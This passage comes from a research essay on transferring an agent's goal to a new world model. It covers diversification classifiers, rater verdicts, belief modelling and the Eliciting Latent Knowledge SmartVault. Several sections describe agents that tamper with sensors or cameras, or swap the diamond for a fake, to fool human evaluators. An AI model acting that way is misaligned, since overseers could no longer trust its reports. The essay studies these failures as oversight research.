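3. Train the classifiers to give those conflicting answers more confidently on the selected photos, and apply no pressure to the other 900.

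Small accidental differences between the classifiers can grow into different concepts this way. In practice, ACE processes the photos in small batches and gradually raises the bound from zero. The intended pair receives the lowest possible penalty as long as each pattern of disagreement is at least as common as the bound. Daniels and colleagues point out that this guarantee is fairly weak, since ordinary training, with no penalty for agreement, has it too.

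Mix rates are probably low in most cases where someone transfers a goal. The two rules for counting people differ over conjoined twins and artificial legs, and a random sample of rooms might contain very few of either. If the unlabelled data contain no such cases, none of these methods can work, and somebody would have to look for some or make them up.

### HappyFaces and the clustering objection

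*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a test for low mix rates designed by Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman work. The test uses photos of faces with the word HAPPY or SAD written across them. In the labelled photos, smiling faces are always marked HAPPY and the others are always marked SAD. The unlabelled photos include all four combinations. A smiling face marked SAD is "happy" if the labels were about expressions and "sad" if they were about the text, and nothing in the labelled photos favours either reading. The software has to learn both classifiers. A person can then say how to classify one conflicting photo, which also reveals what the labels were supposed to mean.

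The score is the share of photos that the two classifiers label correctly in a separate set with equal numbers of each combination. Half of those photos involve no conflict, so software that labels them correctly and guesses on the rest can score 0.75. With a mix rate of 10%, the best method that Aligned AI tried scored 0.925. If it made no mistakes on the photos without a conflict, it got 85% of the conflicting ones right. Its normalised area, which is roughly its average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%, was 0.903. Nobody gave verdicts in this test, because the way the company had built the photos determined the correct labels for both readings. The scores therefore measure only how well the software generates candidates.

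In the comments on the benchmark, Koen Holtman objected that the task is essentially clustering. Software could sort the unlabelled photos into four groups by appearance and find the two that match the labelled photos. It could then make two classifiers by assigning the remaining groups to "happy" and "sad" in each of the two possible ways. Holtman didn't expect this simple version to win, since the sorting step ignores the labels, but he thought a specialised clustering method could use them. He also noted that anyone buying such a system would want its engineers to build in what they knew about the problem, although the benchmark treats that as cheating. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of detecting and correcting splintering in a system already in use, where the software would assist engineers who had that knowledge.

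This reply clarifies what the benchmark is for, but it doesn't answer the point about clustering. Thinking of the task as clustering also shows that there are four ways to label the two conflicting groups, all of which fit the labelled photos.

| What "happy" means | Smiling, marked SAD | Not smiling, marked HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Happy | Sad |
| Marked HAPPY | Sad | Happy |
| Either one | Happy | Happy |
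| Both together | Sad | Sad |

If a rater says that a smiling face marked SAD is sad, "happy" could still mean either "marked HAPPY" or "smiling and marked HAPPY". A second verdict, on a frowning face marked HAPPY, would decide between them. Software that learns only two classifiers may never include the combined reading. Requiring both features is a bit odd for faces, but a cautious hospital might well require both a stopped heart and a dead brain before declaring someone dead.

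### How good the candidates are

The improvements are largest on artificial data. Pagliardini and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. On test images with random colours, an ordinary classifier got 12.3% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT classifiers got 90.2%. Results on more natural data vary. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% in detecting tumours in images from a hospital not in the training data. It raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in recognising household objects in a new style of picture.

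Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on a well-known problem with chest X-rays. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can do well by recognising drains. Detection matters most for patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. With DivDis, the probability that the classifier ranked one of these patients above a healthy person rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

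The unlabelled data also need to resemble the cases the classifier will be used on later. In one of the D-BAT tests, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or a truck, and the true label depended on the vehicle. The better classifier reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. An agent's designer might have trouble getting suitable data, since the new model may describe situations that nobody has yet encountered.

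*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the same digits and vehicles to study the mix rate. D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle conflicted in every unlabelled image, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half, as the later proofs would predict. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. In tests on Waterbirds and the household objects, using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

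Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%, but got worse as the rate increased. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. ACE therefore tolerates a wider range of mix rates than the other methods, but its user still needs a rough idea of the true rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound gradually and stopping before the loss on held-out data gets much worse. They acknowledge using the true mix rates to decide how much worse was too much.

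They also tested the methods on the original version of Waterbirds, whose labelled images include a few birds on the "wrong" background. The labels covered only the type of bird, but the table also shows how well one of the two classifiers recognised the background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, in the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
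| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |

ACE's clearest advantage is on backgrounds. This matters for people choosing between classifiers, because one that responds partly to the bird and partly to the background doesn't match anything they might have meant. ACE's lead over DivDis in the last column is less convincing, since DivDis's figure varied by about 8 points between runs. Aligned AI also helped fund the work and is seeking a patent on the method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

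The test closest to an agent's goal involves falsified measurements. In one of its two datasets, an agent must keep a diamond safe in a vault, and several sensors report whether it is there. The sensors are always right in the trusted cases, but in the others the agent may have tampered with them to hide a theft. "The diamond is there" and "all the sensors report that the diamond is there" both fit the trusted cases, so they are two candidate extensions of the same goal. The other dataset applies the same idea to generated stories.

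Daniels and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a faked one. The best method looked for cases where the measurements contradicted one another, and it scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of it on the diamonds and did less well on the stories, though it still beat DivDis and two simpler methods there.

ACE did not use the measurements in the untrusted cases, so it might still work against an agent that falsifies every sensor and leaves no contradictions. However, the researchers helped it by using a bound of 10% when about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes, and by building in the fact that the agents never tampered when the diamond was safe.

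### How many verdicts the choice needs

With perfect labels, choosing between classifiers can take very few of them. On the images of digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues needed only one label to pick the right classifier if it was for an image on which the classifiers strongly disagreed. With randomly selected images, they needed about 32. On Waterbirds, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that retrained a classifier on 128 labels.

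Human raters make mistakes, so one verdict may not be enough. Suppose there are two candidates, raters see only cases on which these disagree, and each verdict has the same probability e of favouring the wrong one. If the verdicts are independent and the majority of five decides, the wrong candidate wins whenever three or more are mistaken. The probability of this is

P = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

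| Raters' error rate | Chance that the wrong candidate wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% |

Five verdicts are enough if raters are wrong 10% of the time, but if they are wrong 40% of the time, it would take more than 130 to reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 1%. These figures assume that raters make their mistakes independently. If the same misleading description has fooled all of them, more verdicts won't help. The figures also assume that there is a correct verdict. When five people split three to two over whether a lake of XYZ is water, the concept of water may not settle the question.

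The calculation counts only verdicts on disputed cases. If the tester picks cases at random and the mix rate is 10%, it takes about 50 verdicts to get five useful ones, and at 1% it takes about 500. Lee and colleagues prove a more general result for random cases. To pick the best of N candidates with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. For two candidates, a 5% risk of choosing wrongly and a difference of 0.1, this gives about 880 labels.

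That is far more labels than an easy comparison needs. If one candidate is always right, the other is wrong on 10% of cases and the labels are perfect, then 29 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one on which the two differ, and one such case is enough to identify the right candidate. The formula is still useful for seeing what affects the number of labels needed. Adding candidates increases it only slightly, but halving Δ quadruples it. Rater errors reduce Δ. If one candidate is always right, the other is wrong on a share r of cases, and raters err at the same rate e on every case, the measurable difference is r(1 − 2e). An error rate of 40% cuts it to a fifth of r.

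A tester can keep the losing candidate but give it less weight. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe a method called HyRe, which gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−L), where L is the number of labelled cases it gets wrong. If two candidates split five verdicts four to one, the winner gets 95% of the weight, but if the split is three to two, it gets only 73%. The researchers used HyRe to adapt reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, to particular users and tasks. With one to five labelled examples, HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 tasks. The weights could also warn a tester when a few more verdicts could easily reverse the result, as they could for a winner with 73% of the weight.

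The cases used to choose between candidates are no longer held out, so the tester needs new cases to measure how good the winner is. If two candidates give opposite answers in five cases, the winner must agree with at least three of the five human verdicts, even if both candidates are useless.

### When none of the candidates is right

Raters can only choose from the candidates the software has found. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues consider generating candidates the critical stage, and they assumed a perfect choice afterwards so that they could study generation separately. Pagliardini and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues report accuracies that also depend on labels a tester transferring a real goal wouldn't have. The D-BAT figures are for whichever classifier did better on labelled validation data, and in the comparison across mix rates, the ACE researchers used the correct test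 labels to match each classifier to a concept. These results therefore measure how good the available candidates were, not whether people would have picked the right one.

The right candidate can be missing in several ways. The argument for D-BAT assumes that some classifier does well on both the old data and the new. Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers can also learn to disagree because of an irrelevant feature while still fitting the labelled data. When HyRe's candidates didn't include a good one, reweighting them raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7% on comparisons of which chatbot answer is less harmful. A model trained directly on comparisons of that kind reached 73.3%.

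The evidence that generating more candidates helps is mixed. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two. Lee and colleagues used images made of four smaller pictures, any of which could explain the labels, and found that four classifiers recovered more of the four explanations than two did. But for one of the pictures, even the best classifier was right only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

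Raters who must choose between two bad candidates will still pick one. It would be sensible to let them answer "neither", and to go back to generating candidates if many of them do. This should work reasonably well for the concepts in these experiments, because people can see whether a picture shows a waterbird, a truck or a smile. Raters choosing between two rules about atoms would find it much harder to recognise that the right one was missing.

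## Why verdicts weaken where the new model outruns human concepts

People can judge whether a photo shows a waterbird because the photo contains everything they need and they already know what a waterbird is. Cases that come from an agent's new world model may lack both advantages. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot about to operate on a pet dog. One possible plan would turn the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look well, and its organs would work. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and a body built for one form can't use the other. The mirrored dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve.

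An owner who saw the dog after this operation would wrongly say that it was healthy, because the owner is missing a fact. Verdicts can also fail when raters have the facts but can't work out what follows from them, or when none of their concepts covers the case.

### What each failure looks like in the data

Suppose 100 raters judge the mirrored dog twice, a week apart, with only a video to go on. Nearly all of them will say quickly and confidently, both times, that it is healthy. The tester would see no sign of a problem, because the raters think they are seeing an ordinary dog and answer as they would for one.

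Now suppose the raters learn that the operation reversed every molecule in the dog's body. Few people know enough biochemistry to predict the result. Some dogs are born with their organs on the opposite side and live normally, so an owner might reasonably think the reversal is harmless. Raters who have no idea will guess, so about half will say the dog is healthy, and only about half will give the same answer a week later. Raters with firm but opposing opinions could also split evenly, but nearly all of them would repeat their answers. Guesses are useless for scoring because any goal, good or bad, will match them about half the time.

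Raters who can't work something out may defer to the AI system instead of guessing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how evaluators' prior beliefs affect their oversight of AI systems, warns that people are more likely to defer to a system when they shouldn't if they think it knows more than they do. If the robot reports that the operation was a success, the raters may repeat this. Their answers will then look as confident and uniform as if they had seen only the video.

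A missing concept is harder to illustrate with the dog, because anyone who learns that it will starve knows that the operation was bad for it. But if a company made mirror-image dog food, the dog would thrive as long as the supply lasted, and it would be unclear whether to call it healthy. Its body would work perfectly, but it would starve anywhere that dogs normally live. Until now, almost any dog whose body worked could also live on ordinary food, so nobody had to decide which of the two "healthy" meant. Raters who know every relevant fact may refuse to answer or ask what the tester means. Their answers may also depend on whether they are thinking of the dog's organs or its food.

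A tester could separate the three failures by giving raters the facts in stages. The answers in this table are predictions, not results.

| What the raters know | Likely answers to "Is the dog healthy?" |
|---|---|
| Only what the video shows | Nearly all yes |
| Also that every molecule is reversed | Guesses, except from biochemists |
| Also that the dog can't digest any food on Earth | Nearly all no |
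| Also that a company now makes food it can digest | Split, unstable or refused |

If telling raters one fact reverses nearly all their answers, they had been missing that fact. If biochemists agree while everyone else guesses, the others couldn't make the inference. If people who know everything relevant still refuse to answer, or change their answers when the question is reworded, the problem is probably the concept itself.

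Disagreement among experts suggests but doesn't prove that a human concept no longer applies, because experts also disagree about questions that do have answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI break a hard question into easier ones and assume that a single person can judge each of these clearly and correctly. According to the paper, some of the smaller questions will probably still divide experts.

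### Reading verdicts through the rater's beliefs

In a 2017 experiment, an AI had to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought they saw it grasping the ball. If the trainers had known this, they could have counted the approval in favour of grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a theory of what can and can't be learned from mistaken verdicts.

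They assume that a person cares about a finite list of features, which are high-level properties of what happens. For any course of events ξ, a function λ gives the strength with which each feature is really present. They call λ the person's ontology, a narrower meaning than "world model". The person also attaches a reward R to each feature, positive or negative. The value of what happens is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by its reward:

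G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + λ₂(ξ)R₂ + …

A rater doesn't respond to ξ itself. The rater sees an observation o, such as a video, and forms beliefs about the features. The feature-belief function ε gives the strengths that the rater believes are present, and the verdict is

G_O(o) = ε₁(o)R₁ + ε₂(o)R₂ + …

Verdicts here are numbers, which keeps the mathematics simple. Both formulas use the same rewards, so a mistaken verdict can still reveal what the rater wants. Lang and Forré assume the tester knows λ, ε and all the verdicts, and ask how much this determines about G.

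Suppose two lists of rewards both fit every verdict. Call the difference between them D. Since both lists produce the same verdicts, D must contribute nothing to any of them:

ε₁(o)D₁ + ε₂(o)D₂ + … = 0 for every observation o

Mathematicians call the set of all such differences the kernel of the belief function, or the set that it sends to zero. D can still change the value of what really happens, because that value depends on λ instead of ε. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity left by the verdicts is exactly the set of changes in value that these differences produce:

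Amb = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

The belief function E turns a list of rewards into verdicts, the ontology Λ turns it into the values of real events, and V is the set of rewards that the tester considers possible. The ambiguity is everything Λ produces from the reward lists that E maps to zero.

### The mirrored dog in numbers

Take two features, "looks healthy" and "mirrored". An ordinary healthy dog has the true features (1,0), and the mirrored dog has (1,1). Raters who watch the videos see (1,0) for both. One owner has the rewards (1,−5) and would hate to have the dog mirrored, while another has (1,0) and wouldn't care.

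| | Ordinary dog | Mirrored dog |
|---|---|---|
| True features | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| Features that raters register | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| True value with rewards (1,−5) | 1 | −4 |
| True value with rewards (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict with either list of rewards | 1 | 1 |

The two owners give identical verdicts, but the agent should treat their dogs in opposite ways. If a sick dog left untreated is worth 0, an agent that has learned the rewards (1,0) will go ahead with the operation that mirrors the dog, since 1 is better than 0. An agent that has learned (1,−5) will leave the dog alone.

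The belief function sends every list of the form (0,t) to zero. Adding (0,t) to the rewards leaves the ordinary dog's value unchanged and raises the mirrored dog's value by t, which can be any number, positive or negative. The verdicts therefore determine the value of an ordinary dog but put no limit on the value of a mirrored one, and are even compatible with an owner who wants the dog mirrored. In Lang and Forré's example of the same problem, an evaluator misses a security flaw in one of four blocks of code, and the verdicts then fit a goal that rewards security flaws. Adding more raters who miss the same feature would just give the same equation.

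Under the theory, the verdicts only fail to settle which of the two lists of rewards is correct. Scoring a transferred goal by simple agreement is worse, because it can favor the wrong list. Suppose a tester uses the two dogs as held-out cases and counts any difference from the raters as an error. The goal with rewards (1,0) would get full marks, and the goal with rewards (1,−5) would get only half. If the owner's rewards are in fact (1,−5), a tester who relies on these scores would choose the goal that will kill the dog.

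### When the ambiguity disappears

The ambiguity is zero when every change in rewards that leaves the verdicts unchanged also leaves the value of real events unchanged. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater complete if it meets this condition. They show that a model is complete if the true features of every possible course of events can be made by scaling and adding lists of features that raters register in some observation. If the tester knows nothing in advance about the rewards, this second condition is also necessary.

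In the example, the raters need to see one more dog and be told that it is mirrored and how this will affect it. They then register (1,1). An owner with the rewards (1,−5) gives this dog −4 and an owner with (1,0) gives it 1, so a single verdict on it is enough to tell the two owners apart, even if the raters still misjudge the mirrored dog in the video.

Verdicts from people who misjudge some cases can still be useful, but only because the tester knows which cases they misjudged. Suppose a tester has verdicts on ten mirrored dogs from an owner who has the rewards (1,−5) but noticed the mirroring only once. If the tester assumes that the owner noticed it every time, the average of nine 1s and one −4 is 0.5, and mirroring looks acceptable. A tester who knows what the owner believed treats the nine as verdicts on ordinary dogs and gets the right answer, −4, from the remaining verdict.

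Lang and Forré conclude that, for practical purposes, if a bad feature can occur, raters must sometimes notice it. This is much easier than understanding everything, but noticing a feature isn't always enough. For example, if the only dogs that raters recognised as mirrored had also been stolen, low verdicts might be due to the theft rather than the mirroring.

Knowledge about the rewards can replace some verdicts. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a tester wants to know what stories a child called Alice enjoys. Four features matter, and her verdicts on four suitable stories are enough to work out all four rewards. If the tester already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three stories are enough. Similarly, someone who already knew that owners dislike mirroring five times as much as they like a healthy-looking dog would need a verdict only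 on the ordinary dog.

Such knowledge could probably come only from the people whose values are in question. Flint compares the dog with a diamond. Moving or rotating either does no harm. Mirroring is just as simple, but it would kill the dog while leaving intact everything people value in the diamond. An agent therefore couldn't tell which changes are safe from their geometry alone. It could refuse to judge anything mirrored, but someone would first have to think of mirroring, and then of each other operation that kills dogs without harming diamonds.

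### True features that may not exist

The theory covers hidden facts and hard inferences, which Lang and Forré treat separately. A person may not have access to everything that happened, or may see all of it but be unable to compute its features, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct. Lang and Forré also mention that people may be unable to state their rewards as numbers, but that is a problem with measuring preferences, which is different from having no concept for the case.

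When a concept is missing, the first difficulty is specifying λ, the true feature strengths. Lang and Forré describe these strengths as idealised, since the person may be unable to compute them, but λ still gives every feature a definite strength in every case. The right strength is unclear for the mirrored dog that lives on special food. Suppose "healthy" is the only feature, with a reward of 1, and raters register 1 for an ordinary dog. One tester sets the special-food dog's strength at 1 because its body works, while another sets it at 0 because it can't live on ordinary food. The verdict on the ordinary dog fixes the reward, so the ambiguity is zero in both testers' models, even though the special-food dog is worth 1 in one and 0 in the other. The formula doesn't measure this uncertainty because each tester settled it when choosing λ.

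The same assumption is common in the theory of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the standard approach treats people's true preferences as a function f: X → Y, from cases to answers, that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Early work on debate between AI systems assumed that the AI could solve a class of extremely hard problems that included f, while a human judge could solve only problems that a computer can solve quickly. These are good models of a rater who can't work something out, but a function gives exactly one answer for every case, so f can't represent a case that people's preferences leave open.

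Lang and Forré do relax the requirement that the tester know λ and ε exactly. They propose using a large AI model's internal features as a substitute. This works if the substitute is complete and a single linear translation, Ψ, turns the AI's features into the person's. Ψ must also turn a simulation of the rater's beliefs into the real ones:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

The hats mark the AI's versions. Ψ is a correspondence like de Blanc's φ, except that it connects features instead of states, and nobody has to write it down as long as it exists. Lang and Forré assume that a capable enough AI will have an exact translation for λ. They call the requirement about beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. To support the translation, they cite research on sparse autoencoders, which convert language models' internal activity into features people can interpret. This research is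 some evidence that human concepts can be recovered from an AI's representations, but it gives much less reason to expect a translation to settle cases the human concept leaves open.

### A model with no diamond in it

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates the SmartVault, a building whose many sensors and moving parts protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they will like. Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The people watching can't tell, but the predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly.

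Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter that uses the information in the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They might instead get an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers its evaluators would approve. So far, the only difficulty is that the diamond's theft is hidden, since people understand what it means for a diamond to be gone.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes the problem precise by representing both the person's knowledge and the predictor's as Bayes nets. These are networks of variables, called nodes, and each node's probabilities depend on the nodes leading to it. The person's network might have a node for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. Translating between these is easy, since the reporter can search the positions until it finds the diamond and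 then check whether that position is inside the vault.

Christiano and colleagues then consider better and better ways of obtaining correct labels. In the most ambitious, people change their own network in whatever way lets them predict the video best. The hope is that they would learn some new physics and keep their ordinary understanding of diamonds and robbers. But the best network may contain none of the familiar nodes. People who adopted it could predict every pixel and have no way to say whether the diamond was in the vault. The paper calls this an ontology mismatch. A footnote adds that the network might keep the old nodes but change what they mean, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People would then give steady, unanimous verdicts about something other than diamonds, and repeating the question a week later wouldn't reveal the change.

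An ontology mismatch could resemble a revolution in physics, with an AI that models the world as vibrating strings while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use this example but don't expect it to be typical. An AI might also make long-range predictions about society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, where the AI's internal variables aren't more detailed or more general versions of human ones and people wouldn't recognise them as concepts at all. Their evidence for this kind of mismatch was fairly thin. They pointed out that people could recognise some structures inside the large language models of 2021 but not a great many others.

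Christiano and colleagues also give a reason for hope. If aliens gave us the program they were using to simulate our universe, we might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover it ourselves. We might still need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to tables and people, because we could watch it run. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. This is plausible for the vault, where a good translation would have to fit an enormous number of observations. They aren't satisfied with this argument, because they want to describe how people would know that a correspondence was correct for any network. They admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

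### Values that nobody has translated

Wei Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people have not restated their values in terms of physics. If he is right, a rater has no such restatement to consult. In the everyday model, a person simply has a certain amount of pain. Physics includes no such quantity, and nobody has worked out exactly which patterns of moving particles are pain. People can still act on their values because they use the everyday model to decide what matters.

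This suggests that a rater's ability to recognise pain won't extend far beyond the creatures for which the everyday model works. Dai doubts that the arrangement could survive in a future where many people have minds of an unfamiliar design, run as enormous numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. We also have little past experience to go on. Losing faith in God is a popular example of a human ontological crisis, but Dai considers it at most a mild one, because it leaves a person's model of themselves, other people and matter mostly unchanged.

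He also raises the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. The everyday model evolved as a jumble of rules of thumb. Many people dislike moral rules that seem arbitrary, so they would want a translation to follow some principle, and there may be no principle that fits the jumble. If so, raters who refuse to answer may be right that there is nothing to report.

One reader of the essay objected that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them. Another didn't find applying morality a daily struggle and asked for a serious practical problem. The reply was to ask when a fetus or a baby begins to feel pain that matters morally, and which animals do. Those questions are old and people still disagree about them, which supports Dai's claim that the everyday model has gaps but doesn't show that physics created them.

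A stronger objection is that there are too many translations. If the robot in Dai's example only has to keep collecting coins in ordinary houses, countless goals stated in terms of particles will meet that requirement. Verdicts can help us choose among these goals only in strange cases, where raters have the least basis for judgment.

Another reader thought that goals about everyday things already apply to the physical world. The world produces a picture in somebody's head, and the picture produces a judgment. Together, these steps give a judgment about physical states, so no separate translation is needed. Collecting verdicts does more or less this, but in Lang and Forré's terms it gives the value of what people believe has happened, calculated from ε. The agent's designer wants the value of what did happen, calculated from λ. The mirrored dog would pass because verdicts depend on what people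 believe. Correcting the picture first would fix that case, because everyone agrees what a correct picture of a starving dog is, but there may be no agreed correct picture of a group mind.

### Cases that are settled but hard to label

Verdicts are stronger than all this could suggest, because many cases that people can't label still have definite answers. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, nobody watching the video can tell, but anyone who found out would say that the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues limit their project to questions like this, whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They count a quick swap as a clear theft, but set aside a case in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

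Such cases can also be tested because they have definite answers. One suggestion is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the raters. The operator knows about the fake and can supply the correct label. This works only for tricks that a person can think of, so it can't produce a case that depends on physics nobody understands. Where it does work, the tester has better evidence than the raters' verdict, even when that verdict is confident and unanimous.

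People can sometimes replace an unclear question with a clearer one. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. There may be no answer to whether it is still the same chair. But it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, and people often wanted to know whether anything had. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. It may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry, but it is much clearer whether it came from a strawberry plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual.

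Even a mistaken concept can support definite verdicts. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, an AI that knows about viruses should tell these people that there was miasma, because something real is causing the pattern they use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say that there wasn't. The researchers accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and they wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of an AI's training. Still, the example suggests that a concept can remain useful when it is no longer part of the best available theory.

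They also argue that clear cases may be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, they say, something has already gone wrong. An agent could reject any plan that leads to such a situation without deciding what the words mean there. The robot could then choose an operation that leaves the dog able to eat what other dogs eat, without needing to know whether a mirrored dog on special food is healthy.

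This is a strong reply when the goal is to keep things much as they are. It only requires someone to ask the right question, and "Will the dog be able to eat?" is a better one than "Is the dog healthy?". The reply is less helpful when an unclear case arises without the agent's doing. If conjoined twins walk into a room with a limit of ten people, nothing has gone wrong, but the agent that runs the building still has to count them somehow. If people choose to copy themselves, an agent whose goal is to give everyone an equal say will have to decide how many votes the copies get. It can't avoid the question by choosing a different plan, and if it refuses to count the copies, it has decided to give them no votes.

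## How the description and order of cases change the verdicts

An agent books journeys, and its goal is that every passenger arrives alive. Its old world model contains people and towns, but its new one contains only atoms. Using the new model, the agent finds a new way to send a passenger called Tom from London to Leeds. A machine in London records the arrangement of the atoms in his body and takes the body apart, and a machine in Leeds puts other atoms into the same arrangement. Under the transferred goal, this counts as a safe arrival. A tester who wants people's verdicts on the case must describe it to them, and it is hard to do that without suggesting an answer.

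### The writer's own correspondence

The writer can describe a case in the old model's terms, in the new model's terms, or by saying plainly what an onlooker would see.

| Terms | Description | Did Tom arrive alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Tom gets into a machine in London and gets out of one in Leeds. | Plainly yes |
| Old | A machine kills Tom in London, and another builds a replica of him in Leeds. | Plainly no |
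| New | Atoms in a certain arrangement disperse, and other atoms form the same arrangement elsewhere. | Hard to say |
| Observable | A man gets into a machine in London, which is then empty. A man who looks and talks like him gets out of one in Leeds. | Depends on the reader |

Terms from the old model are the easiest to understand, but the writer can't use them without deciding what they apply to in the new model. In de Blanc's notation, the transferred goal gives a new state s the value U(φ(s)), where φ translates the state into the old model. A writer who says that Tom gets out in Leeds has also translated s, using their own correspondence φ_w, and the raters judge φ_w(s). Their verdicts are close to U(φ_w(s)), so the score measures how often φ and φ_w lead to the same answer. If the designer and the writer both assume that the same arrangement of atoms is the same man, the goal will score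 well whether or not they are right. The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the designer is also the writer.

New terms avoid this, but few raters can follow them. Even when they can, the way the new model divides things up may affect their answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowers the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely viruses with identical symptoms. The protection is the same either way, so this is a framing effect, a change in verdicts caused by how someone describes a case rather than by what happens in it. Moving from a model with one disease to a model with two viruses was enough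 to produce it.

It is probably best to start a description with the observable consequences, because people who disagree about whether Tom arrived or died can still agree on all of them. But they leave out whatever an onlooker can't see, which is how the mirrored dog passed as healthy. The choice of verb matters too. "He remembers Tom's wedding" suggests that the man in Leeds was the groom, while "he describes Tom's wedding as if he remembered it" leaves that open.

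### One operation, described twice

In *The Self and the Future*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1970) imagines a machine that copies the information in each of two people's brains into the other's. He calls the people A and B before the operation, and "the A-body-person" and "the B-body-person" afterwards, because saying that A and B had exchanged bodies would settle who was who. Despite this careful wording, he reached two incompatible answers to that question.

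Before the operation, the experimenter announces that one of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. A and B each say, for selfish reasons, who should get which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the B-body-person, who will have A's memories, and the experimenter tortures that person instead. The B-body-person will complain that this isn't what he chose. Williams works through the other combinations of choices, and they all suggest that A and B have swapped bodies. A was therefore wise to want the money to go to the B-body-person.

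Williams then starts again. Somebody tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. By then you will have lost all your memories, including the memory of this warning, and you will have false ones that fit the life of another living person because they come from his brain. Williams thinks you would be frightened at every stage of this announcement, and that nothing in it gives you a reason to stop being frightened. But the announcement describes one half of the same operation, and in the earlier version the person in your body tomorrow is somebody else.

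He pointed out that the second version says "you" throughout and barely mentions the other man. He couldn't show that either difference was a mistake, and he admitted that he didn't know which choice would be wise. He also noticed that the first version relied heavily on a neat example. If the experimenter had changed A and left B as he was, or had made two people with A's memories, "changing bodies" would not have been the natural description. The writer of a case can therefore influence the verdict by choosing a neat case as well as by choosing the words.

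Ninan (2021) explains in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion has been about the change from the third person to the first. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) tested ordinary people on similar cases and found the same pattern of answers when both versions were in the same grammatical person, so something other than the change of person must have been responsible.

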